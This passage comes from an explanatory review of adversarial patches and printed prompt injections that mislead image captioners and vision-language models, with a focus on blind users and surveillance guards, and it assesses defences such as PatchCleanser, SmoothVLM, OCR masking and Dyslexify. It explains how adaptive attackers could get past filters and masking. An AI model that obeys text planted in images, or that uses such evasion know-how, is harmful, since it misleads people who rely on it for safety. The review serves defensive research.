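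The false words that Cao and colleagues found most effective were ones that fit the scene, and context is least likely to expose those.

People with some remaining sight can also check a system's output against what they see. *NavSight in the Wild* (2026) followed people with low vision who used a phone app that highlights objects on the street, and all of them noticed some recognition errors this way. One also knew that a sidewalk should form a continuous line, so scattered patches of highlighting had to be wrong.

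A second photograph helps if the first error depended on the angle, light or framing, but it helps less against readable signs or patches optimised with EOT. When Hong and Kacorri's app responded "Don't know", participants turned the product to show another side in 119 of 216 cases, which would not remove a note on the wall behind it. They moved the product elsewhere or covered the background in only 24 cases. A successful attack also gives the user a definite answer, and so no particular reason to take another photograph.

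Taking a second picture from farther back might be more useful. In the smart-glasses photographs of Li and colleagues, printed instructions sometimes misled GPT-4o from one metre but never from 2.5 metres, so the second picture would often produce a different answer. However, a blind user who wants a clearer reading is more likely to move closer.

A sighted person is the best check on a false description, because a note that misleads the model won't normally mislead a person. But reaching someone takes time, and people in Alharbi and colleagues' interviews tended to reserve sighted help for important matters. Li and colleagues also printed their texts in Chinese and German, and in fluorescent ink that shows only under ultraviolet light, to make them harder for users to notice. A companion who looked while the ink was lit could still see it glow. An attacker would hardly need these disguises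 against a blind wearer walking alone, who wouldn't see a plain English note either.

### Warnings and second opinions

The simplest way to encourage doubt is to word the caption cautiously. MacLeod and colleagues tested this online with 100 blind and visually impaired people, who each rated captions for ten tweets. Some captions gave the chance of being right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat"), and others the chance of being wrong, either in numbers or in words.

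Stressing possible error made people somewhat warier of captions that didn't fit the tweet. Their average trust was 1.8 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.0 for the positive wording, and their average rating of how much the captions helped them understand the picture was 3.4 out of 5, compared with 3.8. For captions that did fit, the cautious wording slightly raised the helpfulness rating, from 3.8 to 4.0. Expressing the caution in numbers worked as well as expressing it in words. The effects are small, and the evidence for them is weaker than the published significance tests suggest, because the tests evidently treated about 400 ratings as independent when each person had supplied four. An average helpfulness of 3.4 is still high, since all the mismatched captions were at least partly wrong.

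A warning is also unreliable if the confidence score behind it is wrong. In the same experiment, the captioner gave a 98% chance that a picture of an alligator on a golf course showed a horse in a green field. Optimised triggers could make this problem worse, because raising the probability of the false words also raises any confidence score based on that probability.

In a study by Alharbi and colleagues, some people thought a confidence rating would let them discard poor results quickly, while others didn't want more information to listen to.

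A different approach is to get descriptions from several models. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) compared three ways of presenting a picture to 15 blind people: a single description, a list of nine descriptions from three models, and a summary of where the nine agreed and disagreed. Participants had up to four minutes per picture to point out anything unreliable.

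| Presentation | Claims flagged per picture | Real problems flagged, in total | False alarms, in total | Perceived reliability (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 18 | 5 | 5.78 |
| List of nine | 2.24 | 69 | 17 | 4.76 |
| Summary of differences | 2.62 | 91 | 13 | 3.93 |

A "real problem" here means a claim that was false or that the picture couldn't support. The table's totals exclude flagged opinions and irrelevant remarks. The number of false alarms rose, but their share of flagged claims fell from 22% with one description to 13% with the summary, so people didn't simply become suspicious of everything.

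The study's main result, that people identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims, probably overstates how much better they became at spotting errors. Nine descriptions contain more mistakes than one, so people had more to find, and the study doesn't report what share they caught in each condition. The researchers also picked pictures likely to make the models disagree.

People who heard only one description judged it largely by its style. They flagged 24 claims, 13 of them for missing detail. One participant considered a description of a chart very reliable because it contained no hedging, although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors. People who heard several descriptions flagged claims for inconsistency at least 94% of the time. Inconsistency is a much better signal of ordinary errors, which often vary from one model to the next.

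A printed sign can give every model the same false information. Suppose a user points a camera at a staircase with one of Li and colleagues' misleading texts beside it and asks GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the way is clear. In bright photographs taken within two metres, these models denied the hazard in 62%, 62% and 88% of cases. If they failed independently, all three would deny the stairs in about 33% of cases, and only one would mention them in another 46%. If they tended to fail on the same photographs, all three could deny the stairs in up to 62% of cases. For exit directions, the GPT and Claude models never followed the sign, so the user would have heard the right direction or at least a disagreement.

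A correct description may not help much if only one model gives it. Chen and colleagues observed that people distrusted details that only one or two descriptions contained. One participant flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map for this reason. Someone who treats agreement as evidence could dismiss the only description that mentions a staircase. A person at the top of the stairs also doesn't have four minutes to compare answers.

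*Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) discusses a different aid, an earlier system called ImageExplorer that let blind people explore a picture in layers by touch. Using it made them more sceptical of the AI's errors than reading captions did. Exploring by touch might reveal that a supposed object sits in an odd place, but the layers still come from software that a trigger could mislead.

### An absurd caption, a plausible label and a missing person

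If an app describes a user's kitchen as an expanse of water with a bird over it, the user will probably reject the description but still won't know what is in the kitchen. The user mostly loses time and information. A description that gets a flavour or dose wrong is worse because the user has no reason to doubt it and may swallow the wrong medicine.

Omissions are even harder to notice. Chen and colleagues' participants noticed missing details when they knew what to expect, such as the dose on a medicine label. But nobody expects a particular stranger in a corridor, so a description that leaves him out sounds complete. Users can detect some hazards in other ways. With a white cane, they will usually find the first step of a staircase missing from the glasses' description, though they can miss a branch at head height.

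Unlike a blind user, a guard who reads video summaries can check the footage. An absurd caption might prompt him to do so and find a man with a strange printed sheet on his jacket. This only works if absurd captions are rare. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, about 8% of first descriptions contained something false. At that rate, a camera that produced one caption a minute would generate about 115 faulty captions a day, and a guard would soon stop investigating them. This is only a rough estimate, because the rate for a fixed camera could be quite different from the rate for phone photographs.

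The burglar in CAPatch's scenario only needs the caption to leave him out, because the guard then has no reason to look. A plausible false label might instead send the guard to the wrong place. The rate at which blind people in these studies caught errors about groceries can't simply be applied to guards, who know different things about the scene and read a different number of descriptions.

### From the trigger to the harm

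Harm requires a chain of events. Let $V$ mean that a trigger is in view, $F$ that the description is false as a result, $N$ that the user doesn't notice, and $A$ that the user acts on it in a harmful way. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(V)\,P(F\mid V)\,P(N\mid V,F)\,P(A\mid V,F,N).$$

| Step | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|
| A trigger is in view | Researchers placed the triggers themselves, so their experiments give no estimate |
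| The description is false | Many measurements, from 0% to 100% depending on model, trigger and goal |
| The user doesn't notice | Measured for ordinary errors, for instance 51% of wrong grocery labels |
| The user acts on it | Mostly single cases, such as the misread airplane seat, and statements about what people would do |

The product of the existing figures, roughly 32%, is not a meaningful rate for the two middle steps together. GPT-4o's 62% for denied hazards is for stairs, while the 51% of wrong labels that people missed is for groceries they could pick up and shake.

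Ordinary errors could also be a poor guide to deliberate ones, which may be easier or harder to catch. A classifier tends to confuse products that look alike, and these often feel alike too, so its natural mistakes may be unusually hard to catch. An attack that makes the system describe a man as a bird would be easier to notice. But an attacker can also choose a false description because the user has no way to check it.

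No published user study appears to have tested a deliberate trigger. Li and colleagues measured only the models' answers. A user study could safely use Hong and Kacorri's design with a misleading note beside a can of soup. It would show whether people catch errors caused by the note as often as natural ones.

Researchers seldom test even ordinary navigation aids on their intended users. Of the 22 systems compared in *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), five were evaluated with confirmed blind or low-vision participants, and the median study had twelve participants.

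### Responsibility for a misleading sign

The person who deliberately puts up a misleading sign is most obviously responsible, but it may be hard to establish who that was, or that there was a sign at all. Users may not suspect one, and they are unlikely to report an attack if they blame themselves for a bad photograph. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) reports that participants often blamed their own camera work or the lighting when an app made a low-stakes mistake. They were more demanding about medicine, where one said he wouldn't fully trust the AI.

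A building's owner can remove a sign but may have no reason to. To a sighted employee, a note addressed to an AI model looks like a joke or litter. Some misleading text, such as the billboard in Chang and colleagues' test, isn't malicious. An owner can't reasonably be expected to test how every model reads every poster.

App makers are in a better position to act because they choose the model and decide how it treats text in a picture. *AIDEN* argues that an assistant that wrongly reports a clear path without indicating its confidence risks violating the robustness and understandability principles of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the international standard for making digital content usable by disabled people. These principles concern how the software presents information and don't settle who is liable when a third party has tampered with the scene.

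Makers could tell users not to rely on the app for important decisions, as Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues did. The advice is sound, but giving it doesn't free makers of all responsibility when people predictably use the app to confirm medicine doses, sometimes because no sighted person is available. A surveillance company has less excuse for relying on the text alone, because it has the video and staff who can watch it.

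Whoever investigates an incident will need the original photograph, because the sign may be gone by then. The diary app saved each picture with its description and the conversation, which would be enough to show what the model responded to. But the saved material also included salary information and medical labels with users' full names, so using these records to expose an attacker would also reveal private information about the user.

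## How well defences work

Defences are meant to keep the model from producing a false description, or to warn the user before anyone acts on it. A saved photograph helps investigators only after someone has acted on the description.

The hardest test for a defence is an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows about the defence. An attacker optimising a patch with EOT can add a known filter to the random changes and keep only patterns that still work after filtering. Many published tests instead run an existing attack unchanged against the defence, so their results are close to a best case for the defender.

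### Filtering the picture

The defences that need the least computation alter the picture before the model receives it. JPEG compression discards fine detail, reducing the bit depth rounds each colour to one of fewer levels, and a median blur replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours. All three should disrupt patterns that depend on exact pixel values.

Zhang and colleagues tried these filters on CAPatch, the patch worn on a jacket. They measured the attack's success and CIDEr, a score for how closely captions match ones written by people. Strong filtering weakened the attack somewhat, but it also made the captions of normal pictures worse. They attribute the patch's resistance to its already smooth colours and to EOT, which had prepared it for changes in size, brightness and contrast. They didn't optimise the patch against the filters themselves, so an attacker who did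 would probably do better still.

Any trigger that works in front of a real camera has already survived lens blur, sensor noise and usually compression. A filter that removes it has to degrade the image more than the camera does, which also removes details the captioner needs.

HardPatch, the answer-only search in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, also weakened under filtering. For LLaVA-1.5, smoothing, JPEG compression or colour distortion lowered the average similarity between the answer and the attacker's target from 0.831 to between 0.756 and 0.772. Patch diffusion, the most effective defence, lowered it to 0.709. Answers to unattacked pictures already score about 0.45, so patch diffusion removed about a third of the attack's effect. It also brought the average below 0.8, the paper's threshold for success, although the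 paper describes the attack as robust. The paper doesn't report how many answers became correct again, which is what a user would care about.

### Covering the patch without knowing where it is

If defenders knew where a patch was, they could simply cover it. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, found a way to protect image classifiers without this knowledge. They assume a single patch and an upper limit on its size, then cover every part of the picture in turn with square masks. The masks overlap enough that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is. For a picture $n$ pixels wide, a patch at most $p$ pixels wide and $k$ masks along each side, the distance $s$ between neighbouring masks and the mask width $m$ are

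$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1 .$$

Take a 224-pixel picture and a patch 32 pixels wide, which is 2% of the area. With six masks along each side, $s$ is 33 and $m$ is 64. This gives 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the picture. The procedure then works as follows:

1. Classify 36 copies of the picture, each with a different mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
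2. Otherwise, take each copy whose label differs from the majority's. Leave its mask in place, add each of the 36 masks as a second one, and classify the results.
3. If all the double-masked copies agree, return their label.
4. If none of the minority labels passes this test, return the majority label.

Suppose a patch makes the classifier label a dog as a cat. Most of the 36 masked copies still show the patch, so "cat" is the majority label. In one copy, the mask hides the patch and the label is "dog". Adding any second mask to this copy hides only a little more of the scene, so the label stays "dog" and the procedure returns it. If the mask in another copy covers half the patch and the label is "fox", one of the second masks hides the whole patch and changes the label to "dog". The double-masked copies then have different labels, so the procedure rejects "fox".

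Xiang and colleagues proved that the result is always right if the classifier labels the clean picture $x$ correctly under every pair of masks:

$$F(x \odot m_0 \odot m_1) = y \quad \text{for all masks } m_0, m_1 .$$

Here $F$ is the classifier, $y$ the true label and $\odot$ the operation that applies a mask. The proof checks the three points at which the procedure can return a label:

- **All single-masked copies agree.** One of them has no visible patch and so has the right label. The shared label must therefore be right.
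- **All double-masked copies of a minority case agree.** One of the second masks hides the patch, so that copy has the right label, and again the shared label must be right.
- **The procedure falls back on the majority.** Suppose the majority label were wrong. The copy whose mask hides the patch would then be in the minority with the right label, and all its double-masked versions would agree. The procedure would already have returned that label.

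The proof makes no assumption about the patch's colours or position, so it also covers an attacker who has full knowledge of the defence and the classifier. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a vision transformer correctly classified 84.8% of clean pictures without the defence and 83.9% with it. For 62.1% of the test pictures, the condition held for any square patch of up to 2% of the area. The best earlier method had certified 26.0%.

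The 62.1% is a share of labelled test pictures. A defender cannot certify a new picture this way, because the check requires its true label. The share falls as the patch grows, to 46.1% when the patch covers about 8% of the picture and 20.5% when it covers a quarter. CAPatch grew from 2.5% to 25% of the frame as its wearer walked toward the phone, so a defender would have to set the size limit for the closest approach. Two patches of 1% each lowered the certified share to 45.8% in a sample of 500 pictures, even with masks designed for two patches.

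### Why agreement fails for sentences

PatchCleanser checks whether a model's outputs agree when different parts of a picture are covered. Two correct captions are seldom identical, unlike two correct labels for a dog. A captioner might write "a man opening a door" with one part of the picture covered and "a man standing in front of a house" with another part covered. PatchCleanser would treat these as a disagreement, even though both captions could be correct.

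Zhang and colleagues observed this problem when they ran PatchCleanser on CAPatch. One masked copy may hide the whole patch and get an accurate caption, but that caption changes with every second mask, so PatchCleanser rejects it. PatchCleanser then returns the majority caption from the first round, which is probably the attacker's sentence because the patch is still visible in most of those copies. A patch as large as CAPatch's digital version would also need masks that each hide about 14% of the picture, which makes the captions vary even more.

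PatchGuard, the other patch-specific method Zhang and colleagues tried, uses a network in which each feature depends on only a small part of the picture. A patch can then corrupt only a few features, and a masking step removes suspicious ones before the classifier combines the rest. Zhang and colleagues explain that a captioner relies on a small area for each word, so a few corrupted features can still determine the word. With PatchGuard and PatchCleanser, both the attack's success rate and the quality of normal captions fell only slightly.

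A captioner could still have a guarantee for a narrower question, such as whether the caption mentions a person. That question has only two answers, so the proof applies again, provided that the captioner gets the answer right on every double-masked copy of the clean picture. This would protect against keyword hiding, but it would work poorly for a distant person whom two masks can cover completely, and it would leave the rest of the caption unprotected. No one appears to have tested this approach on a captioner.

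*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser's double masking to classifiers that give a picture several labels. This is a step towards defending captioning systems, but a list of labels such as "man", "dog" and "door" doesn't describe who is doing what.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*, adapted masking to VLMs with a method called SmoothVLM. It blacks out a random 5% to 20% of the pixels in up to ten copies of a picture and runs the VLM on each. A second language model judges whether each answer contains the attacker's content, and the majority decides. If a single copy avoids the attack with probability $\alpha$, the vote over $N$ copies succeeds with probability

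$$P = 1-\sum_{j<N/2}\frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\,\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{N-j},$$

where $j$ counts the copies that avoid the attack.

If masking defeats the attack on a single copy with probability $\alpha$, voting over ten copies has a 99% chance of success when $\alpha$ is 0.8, but only 37% when it is 0.4. Voting therefore helps only if masking works more than half the time. In tests on 300 patched image files per model, all of which had fooled the model without the defence, the attack's success rate fell to between 0% and 5%. About 67% to 95% of the answers recovered the content of the original picture.

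The mathematical guarantee covers only the judgement that an answer is free of the attacker's content, and it relies on a value of $\alpha$ estimated from experiments. The judge in these tests also compared answers with the attacker's target, which a real defender doesn't know. A general check for harmful language might replace the comparison when the target is abusive text, but a false report that a corridor is empty contains no harmful language to detect.

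Sun and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that included the random masking in its optimisation. It still rarely worked, and after 8,000 rounds its loss remained above the level needed for success. This is useful evidence for the defence, but the run took less than an hour on one graphics processor, and a longer or better search might succeed.

### Masking words or telling the model to ignore them

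Removing pixels at random probably does little against written triggers, because the text usually stays legible. Ling and colleagues tested two other defences against PPIA, their attack with printed instructions, each in a strict and a loose version. The first defence was a prompt. The strict version told the model to ignore all text in its surroundings, and the loose version told it to ignore only text that was irrelevant to the task or possibly harmful. The second defence used optical character recognition (OCR), software that finds and reads text, to mask either all the text it found (strict) or only words on a prepared list (loose).

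All four defences reduced the attack's success. Strict masking worked best, and the loose versions consistently let more attacks through than the strict ones. A word list is easy to get around because a printed instruction can consist entirely of ordinary words. Ling and colleagues don't describe rewriting their instruction to defeat any of the defences, so the test was fairly easy even for the loose versions.

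Strict masking also stops the model from reading any text to its user. This may matter little for a hallway camera, but a blind person may need a bus number, a shop's name or the dose on a medicine box. If the app masks a wet-floor warning, its description is dangerously incomplete.

Li and colleagues designed TaCo-Guard, a defence for smart glasses, to leave useful signs readable. OCR finds each piece of text, then a language model scores it from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to act as a malicious instruction. The system obscures only text with a high score. This brought most attack success rates close to zero in their photographs, though they warn that masking too aggressively can still remove useful information.

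An adaptive attacker would look for words that mislead the VLM but get a low score from the defence. For example, the word "exit" with an arrow pointing the wrong way isn't an instruction to an AI, and it looks like the signs the defence is meant to preserve. Handwriting that a VLM can read but OCR misses would also get past the defence.

An app could instead answer the question twice, once with the text masked, and tell the user when a sign changed the answer: "I see stairs, but a notice beside them says the way is flat." This requires a second query, and many genuine signs, such as "out of order" on a lift, would also change the answer, but the user would at least know where the claim came from.

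### Reading a sign without obeying it

A better solution would be a model that reads all the text in a picture but follows instructions only from its user. Asking for this in the prompt is a weak version. Westerhoff and colleagues found that a one-sentence warning made little difference against their handwritten notes. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), a study of instructions hidden in pictures of documents, tested longer prompts that tell the VLM to treat such text as data. It optimised its attack images only against undefended models and cautions that its results don't account for adaptive attackers.

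Training seems more promising. *SecPO* (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to resist malicious instructions in text, without using any attacked pictures. The paper then ran the attack from *Repeat-After-Me*, which repeatedly rewrites the instruction in the picture to improve it. With a budget of 1,600, apparently counted in attempts, the attack succeeded 77% to 100% of the time against the undefended model and one with an earlier defence, but never against the newly trained model. The newly trained model could still read normal documents, answering 95.2% of questions about them correctly, compared with 96.0% before the training.

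This is the strongest result for a defence against instructions in pictures, partly because the attack could adjust to its target. But the pictures were documents with digital text, and the attacker wanted to steal private information or trigger harmful actions in software. Nobody appears to have tested such a model against a printed sign.

Separating instructions from data also can't protect against false labels. A note claiming that there are no stairs contains no instruction, so a model can treat it purely as data and still rely on it. In the video tests by Zhu and colleagues, false on-screen claims misled models without giving them any instructions. To detect a false claim, a model would have to check it against the rest of the picture, which may contain nothing that confirms or contradicts a claim such as "exit on the left".

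*Render Before Reading* (2026) found that VLMs are between 2 and 300 times less likely to act on an instruction in a picture than on the same words supplied as text, so it proposes turning untrusted text into pictures. Defences that do the opposite, by extracting a sign's words with OCR and passing them to the model as text, may make the model more likely to act on the sign unless the system filters or clearly marks those words.

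### Changing the vision encoder

Defenders can also change how the encoder represents the picture. *Robust CLIP*, which *PDA* (2026) cites among earlier work, uses adversarial fine-tuning. In essence, this kind of training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\lVert \phi_\theta(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\big\rVert_2^2\right],$$

where $\phi_0$ is the original encoder, $\phi_\theta$ the new one, and $\delta$ a change of at most $\varepsilon$ to any colour value. The training finds the small change that does most damage to the features, then teaches the new encoder to produce the original features anyway. This suits faint changes spread over a whole image file. A printed patch can change its pixels by any amount, so it falls outside the range the encoder has practised on, and a clearly printed word falls even further outside it.

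Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, dealt with words by switching off the parts of CLIP that read them. CLIP's encoder computes attention in many separate units, called heads. To find the ones responsible for reading, the researchers added words to a known area of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went there. With $A_{h,t}(x)$ for the attention that head $h$ gives to tile $t$ of picture $x$, the score is

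$$T_h = \sum_x \frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{text}} A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_t A_{h,t}(x)} .$$

The method then tries switching off heads one at a time, from the highest score down. Switching off a head means removing its contribution to the vector that summarises the picture, and requires no retraining. A head stays off if removing it improves accuracy on pictures with misleading words, and the process stops before accuracy on normal pictures has fallen by one percentage point. In the smallest model, 8 of 144 heads ended up off.

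The table shows accuracy before and after the defence for three of the five models. The photographed notes set has 1,000 photos containing words on real post-its, and the digital words set has words added digitally to ImageNet pictures from 100 classes. In the word-reading test, the model picks the word in the picture from a short list.

| Test | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-bigG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographed notes | 56.3% → 68.3% | 54.4% → 71.0% | 61.0% → 72.9% |
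| Digital words | 46.9% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 72.2% | 61.9% → 78.6% |
| Digital words, blurred with OCR instead | 46.9% → 68.5% | 51.9% → 75.1% | 61.9% → 80.8% |
| No misleading words | 74.4% → 75.0% | 79.8% → 79.5% | 85.1% → 84.7% |
| Reading words | 55.5% → 25.0% | 65.8% → 35.5% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

Digital words had lowered ViT-L's accuracy by 28 points, and Dyslexify restored 20 of them. Finding the text with OCR and blurring it restored 23, and this method beat Dyslexify on all five models. Hufe and colleagues point out that OCR adds work for every picture, whereas their change is made once. Results also varied between collections. On another 180 photographs of notes, Dyslexify raised ViT-L's accuracy from 50.6% to 60.6%, while a rival method that adds a learned prefix to the text labels reached 82.8%.

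Dyslexify is unsuitable for many assistants because of the loss of reading ability, and Hufe and colleagues recommend it only where the risk from misleading text outweighs the value of reading. In its present form, it may not protect a VLM at all. Dyslexify changes only the summary vector, but LLaVA's language model receives the vectors for the individual tiles, so the misleading word can still reach it.

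Hufe and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attacker, reasoning that words can't be optimised with gradients, but an attacker can search without gradients. In CHAI, Burbano and colleagues did this by querying the target and keeping the signs that worked. In one example, a sign that had failed to make a driving system proceed succeeded after a slight change of colours, with the same word on it. An attacker could search in a similar way for words and designs that the remaining heads still detect.

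### More frames, viewpoints, sensors and models

A surveillance system has many frames of the same scene, so it could caption each one and use the most common result. This corrects occasional errors, but a trigger that stays in view causes the same error repeatedly. If the attack works in 80% of frames and the frames are independent, it wins a majority vote over five frames 94% of the time. If it always works in either all five frames or none, it still wins 80% of the time.

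In the CAPatch videos at 1080p, every volunteer's patch produced the bird sentence in at least 84.7% of frames, so a majority vote across frames would have chosen it for all four men. A more sensitive rule would raise an alarm if any frame mentions a person. At 720p, it would have caught one of the four, whose patch failed to hide him in about 7 of 150 frames. At 1080p, it would have caught nobody, because the patches hid the men in every frame. The rule would also raise about 260 false alarms a day at 30 frames per second if the captioner wrongly mentioned a person once in 10,000 frames.

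A second viewpoint helps more than a second frame from the same place. In the vehicle tests by Ling and colleagues, GPT-4o followed the printed instruction 93% of the time head-on and 12% of the time from 60 degrees. If those rates held for two cameras viewing the same sign, GPT-4o's responses to the two views would differ in at least 81% of cases. A mismatch is a reason to stop the vehicle or call a person, though it doesn't show which response is right. An attacker who knew about the second camera could put up a second sign facing it.

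A moving camera sees a scene from different viewpoints without extra equipment. GPT-4o followed the instruction 36% of the time from five metres, so its answer would often change as the vehicle approached. But genuine signs also change a model's answer when they become legible, so a system can't treat every such change as an attack.

Adding a different kind of sensor means the attacker has to fool that sensor too. A thermal camera barely registers a printed pattern, and lidar detects an obstacle regardless of any sign on it. The tests of the two visible-infrared attacks on VLMs described earlier used only image files. But extra sensors help only with facts they can measure, and heat and distance readings can't show which way the exit is or what a medicine label says.

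The value of a second model depends on how often it fails on the same pictures as the first:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(A\text{ fails})\,P(B\text{ fails}\mid A\text{ fails}).$$

Adding a second captioner offers little protection against CAPatch if both use the same type of encoder. CAPatch still hid people from such captioners in about 70% of digital tests. A second captioner with a different encoder should work better, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that attackers could optimise one patch on several models at once. A different encoder may therefore offer less protection against an attacker who knows which models are in use.

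Changing the encoder helps even less against attacks that use ordinary written text, because most VLMs can read the same sign. A second camera angle or a person who can see the scene is a more independent check.
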